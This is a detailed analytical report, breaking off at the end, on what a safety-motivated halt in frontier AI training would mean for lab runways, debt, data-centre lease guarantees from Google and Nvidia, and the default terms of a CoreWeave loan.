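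DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, report that SpaceX's $40 billion debt deal became more expensive as worries about AI spread. Musk credited the deal to SpaceX's range of businesses and its investment-grade rating, according to MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but CoreWeave's bonds were yielding about 15 percent that month, which suggests he was right.

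If xAI stopped training its Grok models, SpaceX would still have its rocket and satellite income, and it could rent the idle chips to other labs. It already rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. In its prospectus, quoted in WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, SpaceX said it expected to sign more such contracts.

The Anthropic contract runs to May 2029 and could bring in $45 billion, but the version disclosed in May allowed either side to end it with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Unless the companies have changed that term, SpaceX's lenders can count on only about $3.75 billion in rent at any time. A halt at Anthropic could therefore cost SpaceX more income than a halt at xAI.

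If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a year-long halt, that idle capacity would cost it $3.75 billion instead of $15 billion.

### Anthropic's debt and the warnings in its filing

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and this debt is now converting to nonvoting preferred stock, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion because the notes became more valuable as its share price rose. Mowshowitz points out that the loss used no cash and that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

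Anthropic's largest new debt appears to be to Broadcom. Exhibits to its IPO filing describe $42 billion of notes that pay the rent on its chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9 percent interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. Postponing that part of its bill would help Anthropic during a short halt, but during a long one the debt would keep growing, from $42 billion to about $54 billion after three years and $65 billion after five.

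Anthropic also arranged to expand its revolving credit line to $15 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic can draw on this line and repay it as needed. If it had drawn the whole line and all of the Broadcom notes, it would owe $57 billion, about 6 percent of its total commitments.

Some reports of Anthropic's debt include the debt of the special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Forkast puts the SPV's debt at $71 billion, but $36 billion of that is from a preliminary deal, and the other $35 billion is from the deal that Apollo and Blackstone arranged. In either case, the SPV owes the lenders and Anthropic owes the SPV rent, so counting both the debt and the rent as Anthropic's would count much of the same money twice.

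Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ mainly in what they include:

| What the total covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cloud purchases from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft | At least $389.9 billion |
| All cloud purchases | At least $475 billion |
| Cloud purchases and chip leases | Up to $750 billion |
| All commitments in November 2026 | About $895 billion |

By contrast, as of June 2026 Anthropic's customers had agreed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. Anthropic acknowledges the mismatch in its filing: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

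Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements, bring forward its debt repayments and put its access to computing at risk (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). If a pause left one large bill unpaid, Anthropic could therefore default on agreements it was still paying in full.

Anthropic also says that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to put safety measures in place, which is when it would have the most reason to stop training. It adds that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety.

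Anthropic's directors have some legal room to accept the cost of a pause. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This could help the directors justify a pause to shareholders, but it would not excuse the company from paying its bills.

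### How long Anthropic could keep paying

A lab's runway is the time until it runs out of money:

runway = cash and available credit ÷ cash lost in each period

Anthropic reported $146.6 billion of cash and credit for the end of September. Nearly all of that was the $131 billion it had on hand and a $15 billion credit line. Banks usually attach conditions to each draw on a credit line, so the $15 billion is less certain than the rest.

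In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz. That implies a profit of about $1.8 billion and costs of about $15 billion. If Anthropic halted training and its sales and costs stayed the same, it would not run out of money. Even if it also shut down its service and kept paying every bill at the third-quarter rate, $146.6 billion would last about 29 months.

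Anthropic's costs are set to rise. Suppose sales stayed at $16.8 billion a quarter and other costs at $5 billion, while the computing bill, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, kept quadrupling each year. Anthropic would lose about $2 billion in the first quarter of the halt, $28 billion in the fourth and $45 billion in the fifth. It would run out of money after about 17 months.

Anthropic was hoping to raise at least as much in its IPO as SpaceX had. In this example, another $75 billion would extend the runway by less than three months, because by then the lab would be losing more than that every quarter. Anthropic's contracts may not require its bill to grow so fast, so 17 months is probably too pessimistic. But on these numbers, a right to delay new capacity could be worth more to a paused lab than a successful share sale.

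### How long OpenAI could keep paying

OpenAI has much less room to keep paying because it is already losing money. Its direct bank debt is probably a minor part of the problem compared with its computing commitments. The $4 billion revolving credit line it opened in October 2024 would cover less than five weeks of its recent losses. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though that total may include plans it could still drop. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030.

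OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Its adjusted costs were therefore $20.9 billion. In the second quarter, it lost $10.1 billion, equal to 150 percent of its revenue, which implies revenue of $6.7 billion and costs of $16.8 billion. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion between the two quarters, but costs grew by $4.1 billion.

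The adjusted loss only roughly measures how much cash OpenAI uses. It reasonably excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, which uses no cash. But it also excludes some cash payments, such as deposits on future capacity, and may include costs that OpenAI has not yet paid.

OpenAI is private and does not publish its cash balance. The table uses an assumed balance of $60 billion at the start of a training halt. Each $10 billion more or less would change the figure in the second row by nearly three months.

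| What happens after training stops | Loss in the first quarter | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and costs hold steady, and OpenAI raises another $30 billion | $10.9 billion | 25 months |
| Sales and costs hold steady, with no new money | $10.9 billion | 17 months |
| No new money, and costs rise by $2 billion each quarter | $10.9 billion | 13 months |
| No new money, and sales fall by 10 percent each quarter | $10.9 billion | 14 months |
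| No new money, and OpenAI cuts $4 billion of costs a quarter | $6.9 billion | 26 months |
| No new money, and OpenAI also stops serving customers | $20.9 billion | 9 months |

Using OpenAI's more recent sales would lengthen these estimates. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). At that rate, with costs unchanged, the loss would be $8.4 billion a quarter, and the runway in the second row would be 21 months. But costs had just risen by $4.1 billion in three months and may well have risen again.

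It is hard to know how long sales would hold up during a halt. New models and price cuts helped produce OpenAI's third-quarter growth, and a halt would stop the new models. Mowshowitz says Anthropic struggled against its rivals on practical model quality in the third quarter, yet its revenue still grew 45 percent, which is mildly reassuring. But an open-ended halt would be much more severe than one weak quarter, because customers have more reason to stay when they expect a better model soon.

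### Losing access to capital

In the table's second row, OpenAI pays every computing bill on time for 16 months and then cannot pay the next one. Before then, cloud companies and their lenders could see that OpenAI was running out of money. They might ask for deposits or refuse new contracts, either of which would bring the first missed payment closer.

Investors might still fund a lab after a halt, but the money could be much more expensive. OpenAI was raising funds in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any public listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that valuation, OpenAI would have to sell about 2.4 percent of the company to raise $30 billion. If investors halved the valuation after a halt, it would have to sell about 4.8 percent. Existing shareholders would dislike this, but OpenAI could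 still pay its bills. The greater danger is that investors might refuse to buy at any price until they knew when training would resume.

Money that investors have already promised may be unavailable too. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and InterCapital reports that up to $20 billion of Amazon's investment depends on milestones. If a halt made Anthropic miss those targets, it could lose funding as well as sales. Cape Fear Advisors describe a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. If Anthropic asked Amazon to slow those deliveries to save money, it might also have to wait longer for the credit.

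### Cutting costs during a halt

In the table, cutting costs by $4 billion a quarter helps OpenAI slightly more than raising $30 billion. That cut would only return its costs to roughly the second-quarter level. To break even at third-quarter sales, OpenAI would need to cut its costs by 52 percent. Halting training alone probably could not save that much while the lab still owed fees for the idle chips.

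A paused lab would save money on whatever it had not firmly committed to buy. It could cancel planned orders, stop hiring researchers, let short-term rentals expire, and use exit clauses like the one in the SpaceX contract. It would save much less on longer commitments, such as the twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus that Cape Fear Advisors list among Anthropic's computing arrangements.

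The lab could also earn money from capacity it no longer needed. If R&D took 73 percent of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter, as it may have in the first half of the year, that share cost about $7 billion. Recovering half of that by serving more customers or subletting chips would bring in about $3.6 billion, twice the lab's operating profit for the quarter. Subletting might need the supplier's consent, but serving more customers probably would not.

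## Guarantees from Google, Nvidia and other companies

TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now also builds AI data centers, is developing the Kentucky campus that Anthropic has leased for twenty years. TeraWulf needs to borrow about $5 billion to build the campus, and few lenders would rely on Anthropic's rent alone for that long. Google has therefore promised to pay the rent if Anthropic doesn't.

By July 2026, Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). Google does this to sell its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), because its customers need buildings to put them in. Cape Fear Advisors' count implies that seven large technology companies have given roughly $120 billion in guarantees for other companies. Google's $44 billion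 is more than a third of that amount, though the two figures have different dates.

A guarantee gives lenders a second company to claim against, so they can judge the risk of unpaid rent by Google's credit instead of the tenant's. When TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds with Google's support in October 2025, investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Moody's and Fitch still gave the bonds junk ratings of Ba2 and BB, although Google's parent is one of the world's strongest borrowers. Lenders need to check a guarantee's terms because it protects them only against the events it covers.

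| What to check | What it changes for lenders |
|---|---|
| Payments covered | A promise to pay rent may leave out electricity, and it does not pay to finish a building |
| Cap | Losses above the maximum stay with the developer and its lenders |
| Start and end dates | If the tenant stops paying before the start or after the end, lenders cannot turn to the guarantor |
| Trigger | If the trigger is missed rent, a halt by itself releases no money |
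| What the guarantor receives | Fees and shares pay it for the risk, while a right to take over the building gives it something to use |

### How one Google guarantee works

Companies rarely publish these contracts in full. The most detailed public example is TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), which covers a site in western New York. A TeraWulf subsidiary called Akela leases the building to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, and Google supports Fluidstack's lease.

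Google has to act if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or defaults on its rent. Akela notifies Google, which has 30 days to check the facts and then has up to three options:

- Google can take over the lease, pay the overdue rent and become the tenant.
- It can let the lease end and pay Akela a termination fee, up to a maximum that depends on the date.
- If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can postpone the decision and cover the unpaid rent in the meantime.

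Google can pay the termination fee instead of taking over the lease only if the default comes after the lease's first six years, or if the equipment in the building can draw less than half of an agreed amount of power. Otherwise it must eventually take over the lease, unless Fluidstack resolves the default first. The power test counts what the equipment could use, so chips that a paused customer had switched off would still count. But if the customer moved its chips elsewhere, Google might be able to leave by paying the fee.

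Postponing the decision would work well for a short pause. Akela's lenders would keep receiving payments, and Akela would try to recover the missed rent from Fluidstack on Google's behalf. If Fluidstack then paid everything it owed, the lease would continue as before.

Paying the fee would make Google a part-owner of Akela. Its share would equal the fee divided by the site's full development cost, so a $1 billion fee on a $4 billion site would buy 25 percent. The published contract leaves the fee schedule blank. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack* puts Google's support at $3.2 billion, compared with $6.7 billion of contracted revenue over ten years. TeraWulf's October bond sale was also for $3.2 billion, which suggests the companies sized the support to repay the debt rather than replace all the lost rent.

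Google also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for about 14 percent of TeraWulf.

Taking over the lease might not commit Google for the full term either. The contract lets Google leave early after taking over the lease, but the published copy omits the terms for doing so.

### Anthropic's leases in Kentucky

The Kentucky guarantee covers Anthropic directly, through three agreements for three buildings. The leases are worth about $19 billion over twenty years, an average of $950 million a year. TeraWulf plans to sell about $5 billion of junk-rated bonds and add $1 billion of its own money, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026). If TeraWulf repaid the $5 billion over twenty years at 7 percent, it would owe $472 million a year, about half the average rent. Another tenant could therefore pay considerably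 less than Anthropic and still cover the debt, depending on TeraWulf's running costs.

Lenders have the least protection before the campus is finished. Anthropic starts paying rent in stages from late 2027, as TeraWulf delivers each data hall. But *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) explains that Google's guarantee for each building takes effect only when the last hall under that lease is ready. TeraWulf expects to deliver the final halls in the second quarter of 2028. If construction stalled before then, Google would owe nothing, and TeraWulf would still owe about $350 million a year in interest at 7 percent.

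Google's guarantee may also end early. Faisal reports that it lasts until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects in 2028. If both forecasts are right, Google will guarantee the rent for less than a year of a twenty-year lease. After that, lenders would depend on Anthropic alone, and it is unclear whether Google would have to guarantee the rent again if Anthropic lost its rating because of a later pause.

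The rating could take longer than TeraWulf expects. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, but Blackstone has warned investors that an investment-grade rating may not follow immediately. While the guarantee lasts, Google faces a rule much like the one in New York. During the first six years of coverage, it must keep backing a lease if the installed TPUs could use 50 percent or more of the power reserved for Anthropic, according to *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026).

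Anthropic and TeraWulf pay Google for this support, and Google receives no TeraWulf shares in return. TeraWulf's shares fell 4 percent on the day it disclosed the guarantee, while shares of two similar companies, Cipher Digital and IREN, fell 18 percent and 9 percent. This comparison is weak evidence for Moadel's suggestion that Google's promise may have limited TeraWulf's decline, because the other two companies' planned projects are in Texas, where the governor-elect has pledged a moratorium on data centers.

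### The Hubbard loan in Texas

In July 2026, banks led by Morgan Stanley prepared a much larger financing for Nexus Data Centers, which is developing a 2,000-acre campus for Anthropic in Hubbard, Texas. The $15 billion package consists of a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit line, according to *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report that draws on the *Financial Times*. Google would guarantee Anthropic's rent and power payments and receive a stake of about 20 percent.

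Colliander cites an argument by Global Data Center Hub that the banks are really lending against Google's balance sheet, and that Anthropic's credit matters only as the trigger. That may be true once the campus is running. But Google's support starts only on completion, as in Kentucky, so investors in the bonds that would replace the loan would have to bear the risk of delays and cost overruns. The banks expected those bonds to be rated junk.

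The banks planned to sell those bonds as soon as Nexus had drawn the loan, but they have reportedly shelved the sale. The reason is unclear. One possible cause is the Texas governor's August 3 order, which paused new data-center connections to the state's main power grid (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The governor also called for an audit of every data center waiting to connect, which led the grid operator to delay its own review (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

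The order does not fully explain a decision to shelve the sale. Nexus plans to power the campus from its own gas plant, and two days after the order, Colliander described the banks as still planning to sell the debt. Weak demand is at least as plausible an explanation. Banks had already spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on Oracle-linked projects, and the Hubbard bonds would have added billions more in debt tied to an unfinished site.

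The banks that made the bridge loan keep the risk until someone refinances it. If Anthropic halted its expansion during construction, those banks would be relying on a guarantee that had not yet taken effect.

### Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave

Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave covers unsold computing capacity instead of rent. In a September 2025 filing, CoreWeave disclosed an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use. The promise runs until April 2032 and depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity and keeping it available.

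The $6.3 billion equals about five months of CoreWeave's revenue at the third-quarter rate and 13 percent of its debt. If it is also the most Nvidia would have to pay, it could cover the loss of one medium-sized customer but not the loss of OpenAI, whose contracts with CoreWeave are worth up to $22.4 billion.

Schmedders calls Nvidia's promise a safeguard. It could help most with loans that outlast their customer contracts, such as DDTL 5.5. If that loan's customers did not renew in 2029, Nvidia might have to buy the capacity until the loan ended in about 2031, provided the order covers those chips.

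The promise would take longer to help if a lab stopped paying mid-contract. The lab would still have a right to the capacity, so CoreWeave would probably have to end the contract before it could treat the chips as unsold. Its lenders would need cash reserves to cover the months in between.

In October 2026, Nvidia was also in talks to directly guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale, a young cloud company developing a 460-megawatt data center that Anthropic plans to use, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. The companies had not yet signed a deal. Such a guarantee would protect Nscale's lenders even if nobody wanted the computing capacity.

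### Who would pay and who would get the chips

Under these promises, a guarantor has to pay only if the lab, or the cloud company between it and the landlord, fails to pay or leaves capacity unsold. A halt in training does not trigger payment by itself. The table assumes that the buildings are finished and that a long halt has left the tenant or customer unable to pay.

| Promise | Who pays | Who gets the capacity | Could the guarantor use it? |
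|---|---|---|---|
| Google, New York | Google pays the rent or, in some cases, a capped fee | Google if it takes over the lease; otherwise Akela looks for a new tenant | Yes, though Fluidstack's largest customers can ask to stay for up to a year |
| Google, Kentucky | Google, unless Anthropic's rating has already ended the guarantee | Probably Google, if it takes over the leases | Yes, since the buildings would contain its own TPUs |
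| Google, Hubbard | Google pays for rent and power | Probably Google, but the terms are not public | Yes, for the same reason |
| Nvidia, CoreWeave | Nvidia, once the capacity counts as unsold | Nvidia | Partly, for its own research and models |
| Nvidia, Nscale (proposed) | Nvidia would pay the lenders | Unclear | Only if the deal gave it access |

Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall after a sale of Anthropic's chips, which would go to the buyer. Meta guarantees the value of buildings that it also rents, so lenders have no second company to rely on.

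Google is in an unusual position because it develops frontier models itself. If Anthropic stopped training for safety reasons and later ran out of money, Google could take over the Kentucky buildings and use them to train Gemini. The lenders would be paid in full, but a competitor would be using the computing capacity for frontier training. Brinsa makes a related point that when AI revenue arrives late, a promise that looked like insurance starts to look like ownership.

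If the halt covered the whole industry, Google could not use the buildings for frontier training, but it could still run existing models there for customers. It would owe the same rent whether the halt covered one lab or all of them, so lenders would be no worse off as long as Google could afford to pay.

### When the same shock hits the guarantor

A guarantee is most valuable when the guarantor's business has little to do with the tenant's. The chance that lenders lose both sources of payment in a year is:

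chance that both fail = chance that the tenant fails × chance that the guarantor fails when the tenant has failed

Suppose the tenant has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year and the guarantor has a 0.2 percent chance. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.01 percent. But if whatever ruins the tenant also raises the guarantor's chance of failing to 2 percent, the combined chance is 0.1 percent, ten times higher. (These probabilities are invented.)

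A collapse at Anthropic would affect Google because Google owns part of the company, sells it computing and has promised it further funding. If Google withheld the part of that funding that Rijo describes as tied to revenue targets, the rent that Google has guaranteed could be missed sooner. Google could still pay from its advertising income, and most of the $44 billion would fall due over many years, so Google itself seems very unlikely to default.

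Nvidia is more exposed to an industry-wide halt, because most of its revenue comes from chips for data centers. Its sales would fall while it had to buy more of CoreWeave's unsold capacity. It could probably still afford $6.3 billion, but larger promises to several cloud companies would be harder to keep.

A more likely problem is that guarantors stop issuing new guarantees while still honoring existing ones. Schmedders argues that a cut in the technology giants' spending plans could make lenders less willing to fund or refinance projects, even if the giants meet all their existing obligations. A developer that started building before securing a guarantee could then run out of money, even if its future tenant had never missed a payment.

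## Testing whether a pause is a default

Lenders can demand early repayment only after an event listed in their loan agreement, so a lab's halt to training isn't enough by itself. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for its DDTL 5.0 loan, a detailed public example, lists fourteen events of default, and a halt to training is not one of them. But if the customer also stopped paying or cancelled its contract, several of the fourteen could follow.

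### Five events that people call a default

| Event | What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's breach of contract | The lab doesn't pay its cloud company, or breaks another promise to it | The cloud company can claim what it is owed and may be able to end the contract |
| Covenant breach | The borrower breaks a promise to its lenders, such as keeping its DSCR above a minimum | The borrower often gets time to fix the problem, and lenders can usually refuse to lend more in the meantime |
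| Event of default | Something on the loan agreement's list has happened, and any time to fix it has run out | Lenders can demand early repayment or seize collateral |
| Credit event | A company named in a credit default swap goes bankrupt or misses a debt payment | The sellers of the swaps pay the buyers |
| Rating downgrade | A rating agency lowers its opinion of a borrower | Nothing, unless a contract refers to the rating |

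Any of these can happen without the others. S&P downgraded Oracle in July 2026 while Oracle was paying all its debts. If a lab missed a month's fee, CoreWeave could still pay its lenders from other income.

The terms can also be misleading. In the DDTL 5.0 agreement, "Credit Event" means a new drawing on the loan, unlike in credit default swaps. "Default" means a problem that will become an event of default if nobody fixes it in time.

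### When a customer contract ends or stops

Under DDTL 5.0, a CoreWeave subsidiary could borrow up to $3.1 billion to buy chips for two customer contracts. CoreWeave guarantees the loan, so lenders can seek repayment from it if the subsidiary defaults. The public copy redacts both customers' names, so the cases below use a hypothetical lab.

Section 7.01(m) deals with customer contracts and data-center leases:

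| What happens to a customer contract | Is it an event of default under this section? | Time to find a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| It ends in full, ahead of schedule | Yes | None |
| The customer cancels part of it | No | Not needed |
| It runs to its agreed end | No | Not needed |
| Someone suspends it, or a court blocks it | Yes, unless the borrower replaces it | 90 days |
| Either side breaks it, with a likely material adverse effect | Yes, unless the borrower replaces it | 90 days |

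A replacement contract must be with a comparable customer, on terms similar to the old ones or at least good enough for the borrower to keep paying the loan. The bank that administers the loan can agree to allow more than 90 days.

A "material adverse effect" is serious damage to the borrower's business or finances, its ability to pay on time, or the lenders' legal rights. The definition covers the borrower and its subsidiaries, so bad news about a lab counts only if it harms them. Such damage is not an event of default by itself, but other clauses depend on it, including the one in the last row of the table.

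The wording leaves room for argument about whether lenders could act if CoreWeave lost only one customer. The termination clause refers to "the Master Services Agreements", which the definitions use to mean the two contracts together. CoreWeave could argue that lenders can act only if both contracts end. Lenders could answer that the same clause later mentions a termination notice under "such" a contract, in the singular. The lenders' reading seems more natural, but a court might have to decide.

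Another dispute could arise over section 7.02, which gives lenders their remedies after an event of default "caused by any Credit Party", meaning the borrower or its subsidiaries. If a lab cancelled through no fault of CoreWeave's, CoreWeave might argue that the lab had caused the default and the remedies did not apply. Lenders would probably win, because that reading would make much of the customer-contract section useless, but the dispute could still delay them.

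### The monthly cash test

Lenders have a second protection that depends only on cash. Under section 6.12, the borrower must have a DSCR of at least 1.35 at the end of each month, measured over the previous three months:

DSCR = (cash received from customers − running costs paid) ÷ (interest and principal due)

An unpaid invoice lowers the ratio immediately because it counts only money received. The tests began in autumn 2026, after the period for drawing the loan had ended.

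Suppose the borrower receives $200 million of fees in three months, pays $40 million of running costs and owes its lenders $100 million. Its DSCR is 160 ÷ 100, or 1.60. Fees could fall by 12.5 percent, to $175 million, before the ratio dropped below 1.35. They could fall by 30 percent, to $140 million, before the borrower could no longer pay its lenders in full from income. If fees were between $140 million and $175 million, the borrower would be in breach, but lenders would still receive every payment.

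CoreWeave can fix a breach by putting cash into the subsidiary as equity, and the test counts that cash as income. The deadline is 15 days after the borrower's next financial statements are due, which for a breach in February 2027 would apparently be mid-June. Lenders can't demand repayment over the breach before then.

From 2027, CoreWeave can use this right in at most three of any four consecutive months. This limit is loose because cash added in one month also counts in the next two monthly tests, so a single large payment every three months could keep the ratio above 1.35 for as long as CoreWeave could afford it.

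The borrower must also hold a reserve equal to the next three months of interest and one month of principal. If it repaid $3.1 billion in equal monthly installments until November 2031, at an assumed 8.5 percent interest, it would owe about $63 million a month and need a reserve of about $106 million. Assuming running costs in the same proportion as before, the reserve would last little more than a month if all fees stopped. The 90 days for replacing a contract would be of little use unless CoreWeave paid the bills in the meantime. The borrower may use the reserve to pay its lenders, but if that leaves the balance too low on a monthly payment date, CoreWeave has 15 business days to refill it.

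Another clause, the cash trap, applies when a material breach gives the customer or the borrower the right to end one of the two contracts, even if neither has ended it. The borrower still pays its running costs and its lenders, but whatever remains goes into a locked account instead of to CoreWeave. In the example, that could be $60 million or less every three months. The borrower can release the money once the breach is over.

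### Four cases

The table applies the test to four kinds of halt after three full months, assuming a starting ratio of 1.60 and unchanged running costs. Because the loan depends on two contracts, the table covers both a lab that pays all the fees and one that pays half.

| What the lab or government does | DSCR if the lab pays all the fees | DSCR if the lab pays half the fees | Terms that could apply |
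|---|---|---|---|
| The lab stops training but keeps paying | 1.60 | 1.60 | None |
| The lab negotiates a 20 percent cut in its fees | 1.20 | 1.40 | Minimum DSCR, and lenders' consent to the change |
| The lab cancels its contract | 0 | 0.60 | Full termination, and minimum DSCR |
| A government orders a halt, and the lab's fees stop | 0 | 0.60 | Suspension, and minimum DSCR |

**Training stops and the lab keeps paying.** The borrower's income is unchanged, and nobody has broken or suspended a contract. Lenders may worry that the lab will run out of money later, but that worry doesn't give them the right to demand repayment.

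**The lab negotiates lower fees.** A 20 percent cut takes $40 million from the example borrower's income. Its running costs stay the same, so the cash left for lenders falls by a quarter, from $160 million to $120 million. Because the test covers three months, the ratio would fall in steps:

| Monthly test after the cut | DSCR |
|---|---|
| First | 1.47 |
| Second | 1.33 |
| Third | 1.20 |

The borrower would fail the second test. CoreWeave would have to add $15 million for every three months to fix the breach fully. On the full $3.1 billion loan, with the installments assumed above, the amount would be about $28 million. That is small compared with the $846 million of interest CoreWeave owed in the third quarter.

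The borrower may also need its lenders' permission to cut the fees. Under section 6.10, it can't change an important term of a customer contract in a way likely to have a material adverse effect unless lenders holding more than half the loan agree. CoreWeave could argue that a borrower with a ratio of 1.20 can still pay its debts, but lenders could reply that the cut makes a covenant breach almost certain. CoreWeave would be wise to ask first, because the agreement has no general grace period for breaking this promise.

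**The lab cancels.** Ending the contract in full may immediately trigger an event of default. With no fees, the ratio would also fall to 0.93 at the first monthly test, since two months of normal income would still count, and then to zero.

If a lab simply stopped paying, CoreWeave could have more time under the customer-contract section, because the 90-day replacement period covers a breach. The extra time might not help much, because the borrower would soon fail the cash test and a missed loan installment is a separate event of default. CoreWeave would have 30 days after the payment date to make up a missed installment with new equity.

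The lab might owe CoreWeave damages for leaving early, and the borrower would have to use that money to repay the loan. But the agreement applies such payments to the last installments first, so the borrower could pass a large sum to its lenders and still be unable to pay the next month's installment.

The lab could also cancel only part of its contract. That would not trigger the clause on full termination, even if the lab gave up most of the capacity, so lenders would have to rely mainly on the cash test. At least one of the two contracts also has a procedure for proposing a replacement customer. If the replacement's credit is no worse than the original customer's, the borrower does not have to wait for lenders to approve.

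**A government orders the halt.** The result depends on whom the government orders to stop. For example, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI lets CoreWeave suspend the service to comply with a court order or a binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave, or because of force majeure (an event outside its control). OpenAI then owes no fees for the service it does not receive. The agreement may or may not support one of these loans.

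If OpenAI were ordered to stop training but CoreWeave could keep the chips running, OpenAI would still owe the fees unless the force majeure clause or another term excused it. The contract lets OpenAI use the chips for its business in general, including services to its own customers. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the chips had become useless to it, because it could still run its existing models on them.

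The contract also has an exception under which OpenAI would still owe its fees if a regulator made CoreWeave switch off the chips solely because OpenAI had broken the contract. The contract requires OpenAI to obey the law, so this exception could apply if the order followed a violation of a safety law.

Courts tend to read force majeure clauses narrowly. A lab that paused voluntarily would have a weaker case under such a clause than one that obeyed an order, because its directors would have chosen to stop, even if they had excellent safety reasons.

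If a government order cancelled a customer's fees, CoreWeave's subsidiary would still owe its lenders the full installment. The loan agreement's force majeure clause protects the banks that administer the loan, not the subsidiary.

It is also uncertain whether suspending the service would count as suspending the contract, since the contract would remain in force. If it did, CoreWeave would have 90 days to find another customer. It might find one if the order stopped only frontier training, because another company could use the chips for other work. If the order ended within 90 days, lenders would probably have no remaining grounds to act, although the agreement expressly mentions only replacement as a remedy.

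### What lenders can do after a default

After an event of default, the administering bank can demand full repayment or move to seize the collateral if lenders holding more than half the loan ask it to. The lenders can also wait or agree to new terms. Repayment becomes due automatically only if the borrower or certain related companies go bankrupt. CoreWeave's affiliates may buy up to 30 percent of the loan, but they can't use that share to vote against a demand for repayment.

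Lenders might prefer to demand repayment early because the penalty the borrower would owe shrinks over time. In the first year after signing, the penalty is based on the interest the borrower would have paid until 2031. In January 2027, it would be about $1.1 billion on a $3.1 billion loan, assuming 8.5 percent interest and a 5.5 percent discount rate. It falls to 2 percent of the loan in May 2027, or at most $62 million, then to 1 percent a year later, and disappears in May 2029. But the penalty is worth little to lenders if neither the subsidiary nor CoreWeave can pay it.

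Refusing to lend more is easier than demanding repayment. While the DDTL 5.0 loan was open for drawing, lenders could refuse a drawing if a covenant breach or a cash trap was in effect, even if no event of default had occurred. In some cases, the customer also had to confirm in writing that it had accepted the new chips. A paused lab that did not want more chips could have held up a drawing by declining to accept them.

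DDTL 5.0 covered up to 71.42 percent of equipment costs. If lenders had refused to fund a $1 billion order, CoreWeave would have had to find the full $1 billion instead of as little as $286 million. This can no longer happen with DDTL 5.0, because its drawing period ended by September 30, 2026. It could still happen with a loan that remains open for drawing, such as DDTL 4.0, if that loan has similar conditions.

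A cross-default clause makes a default on one debt count as a default on another. The clause in DDTL 5.0 is narrow, covering only other debts of more than $35 million that the borrower, its subsidiaries or its immediate owner fail to repay at maturity or have to repay early. The borrower can take on only $25 million of general outside debt, so few of its other debts could trigger the clause. The clause does not mention the parent company's debts.

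Trouble at CoreWeave could still put this loan in default, because a "Guarantor Trigger Event" under the separate parent guarantee is also an event of default under the loan. If the lenders demanded repayment, CoreWeave could owe more than $3 billion under the guarantee. The terms of CoreWeave's bonds would determine whether that put them in default too.

### When credit default swaps would pay

A credit default swap covers one named company. Most standard contracts on North American companies pay if that company goes bankrupt or, after any grace period, fails to pay at least $1 million of borrowed money. They generally do not pay if lenders agree to easier terms. If it is unclear whether a credit event has happened, a committee of banks and investors decides.

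| What happens | Would a swap pay? |
|---|---|
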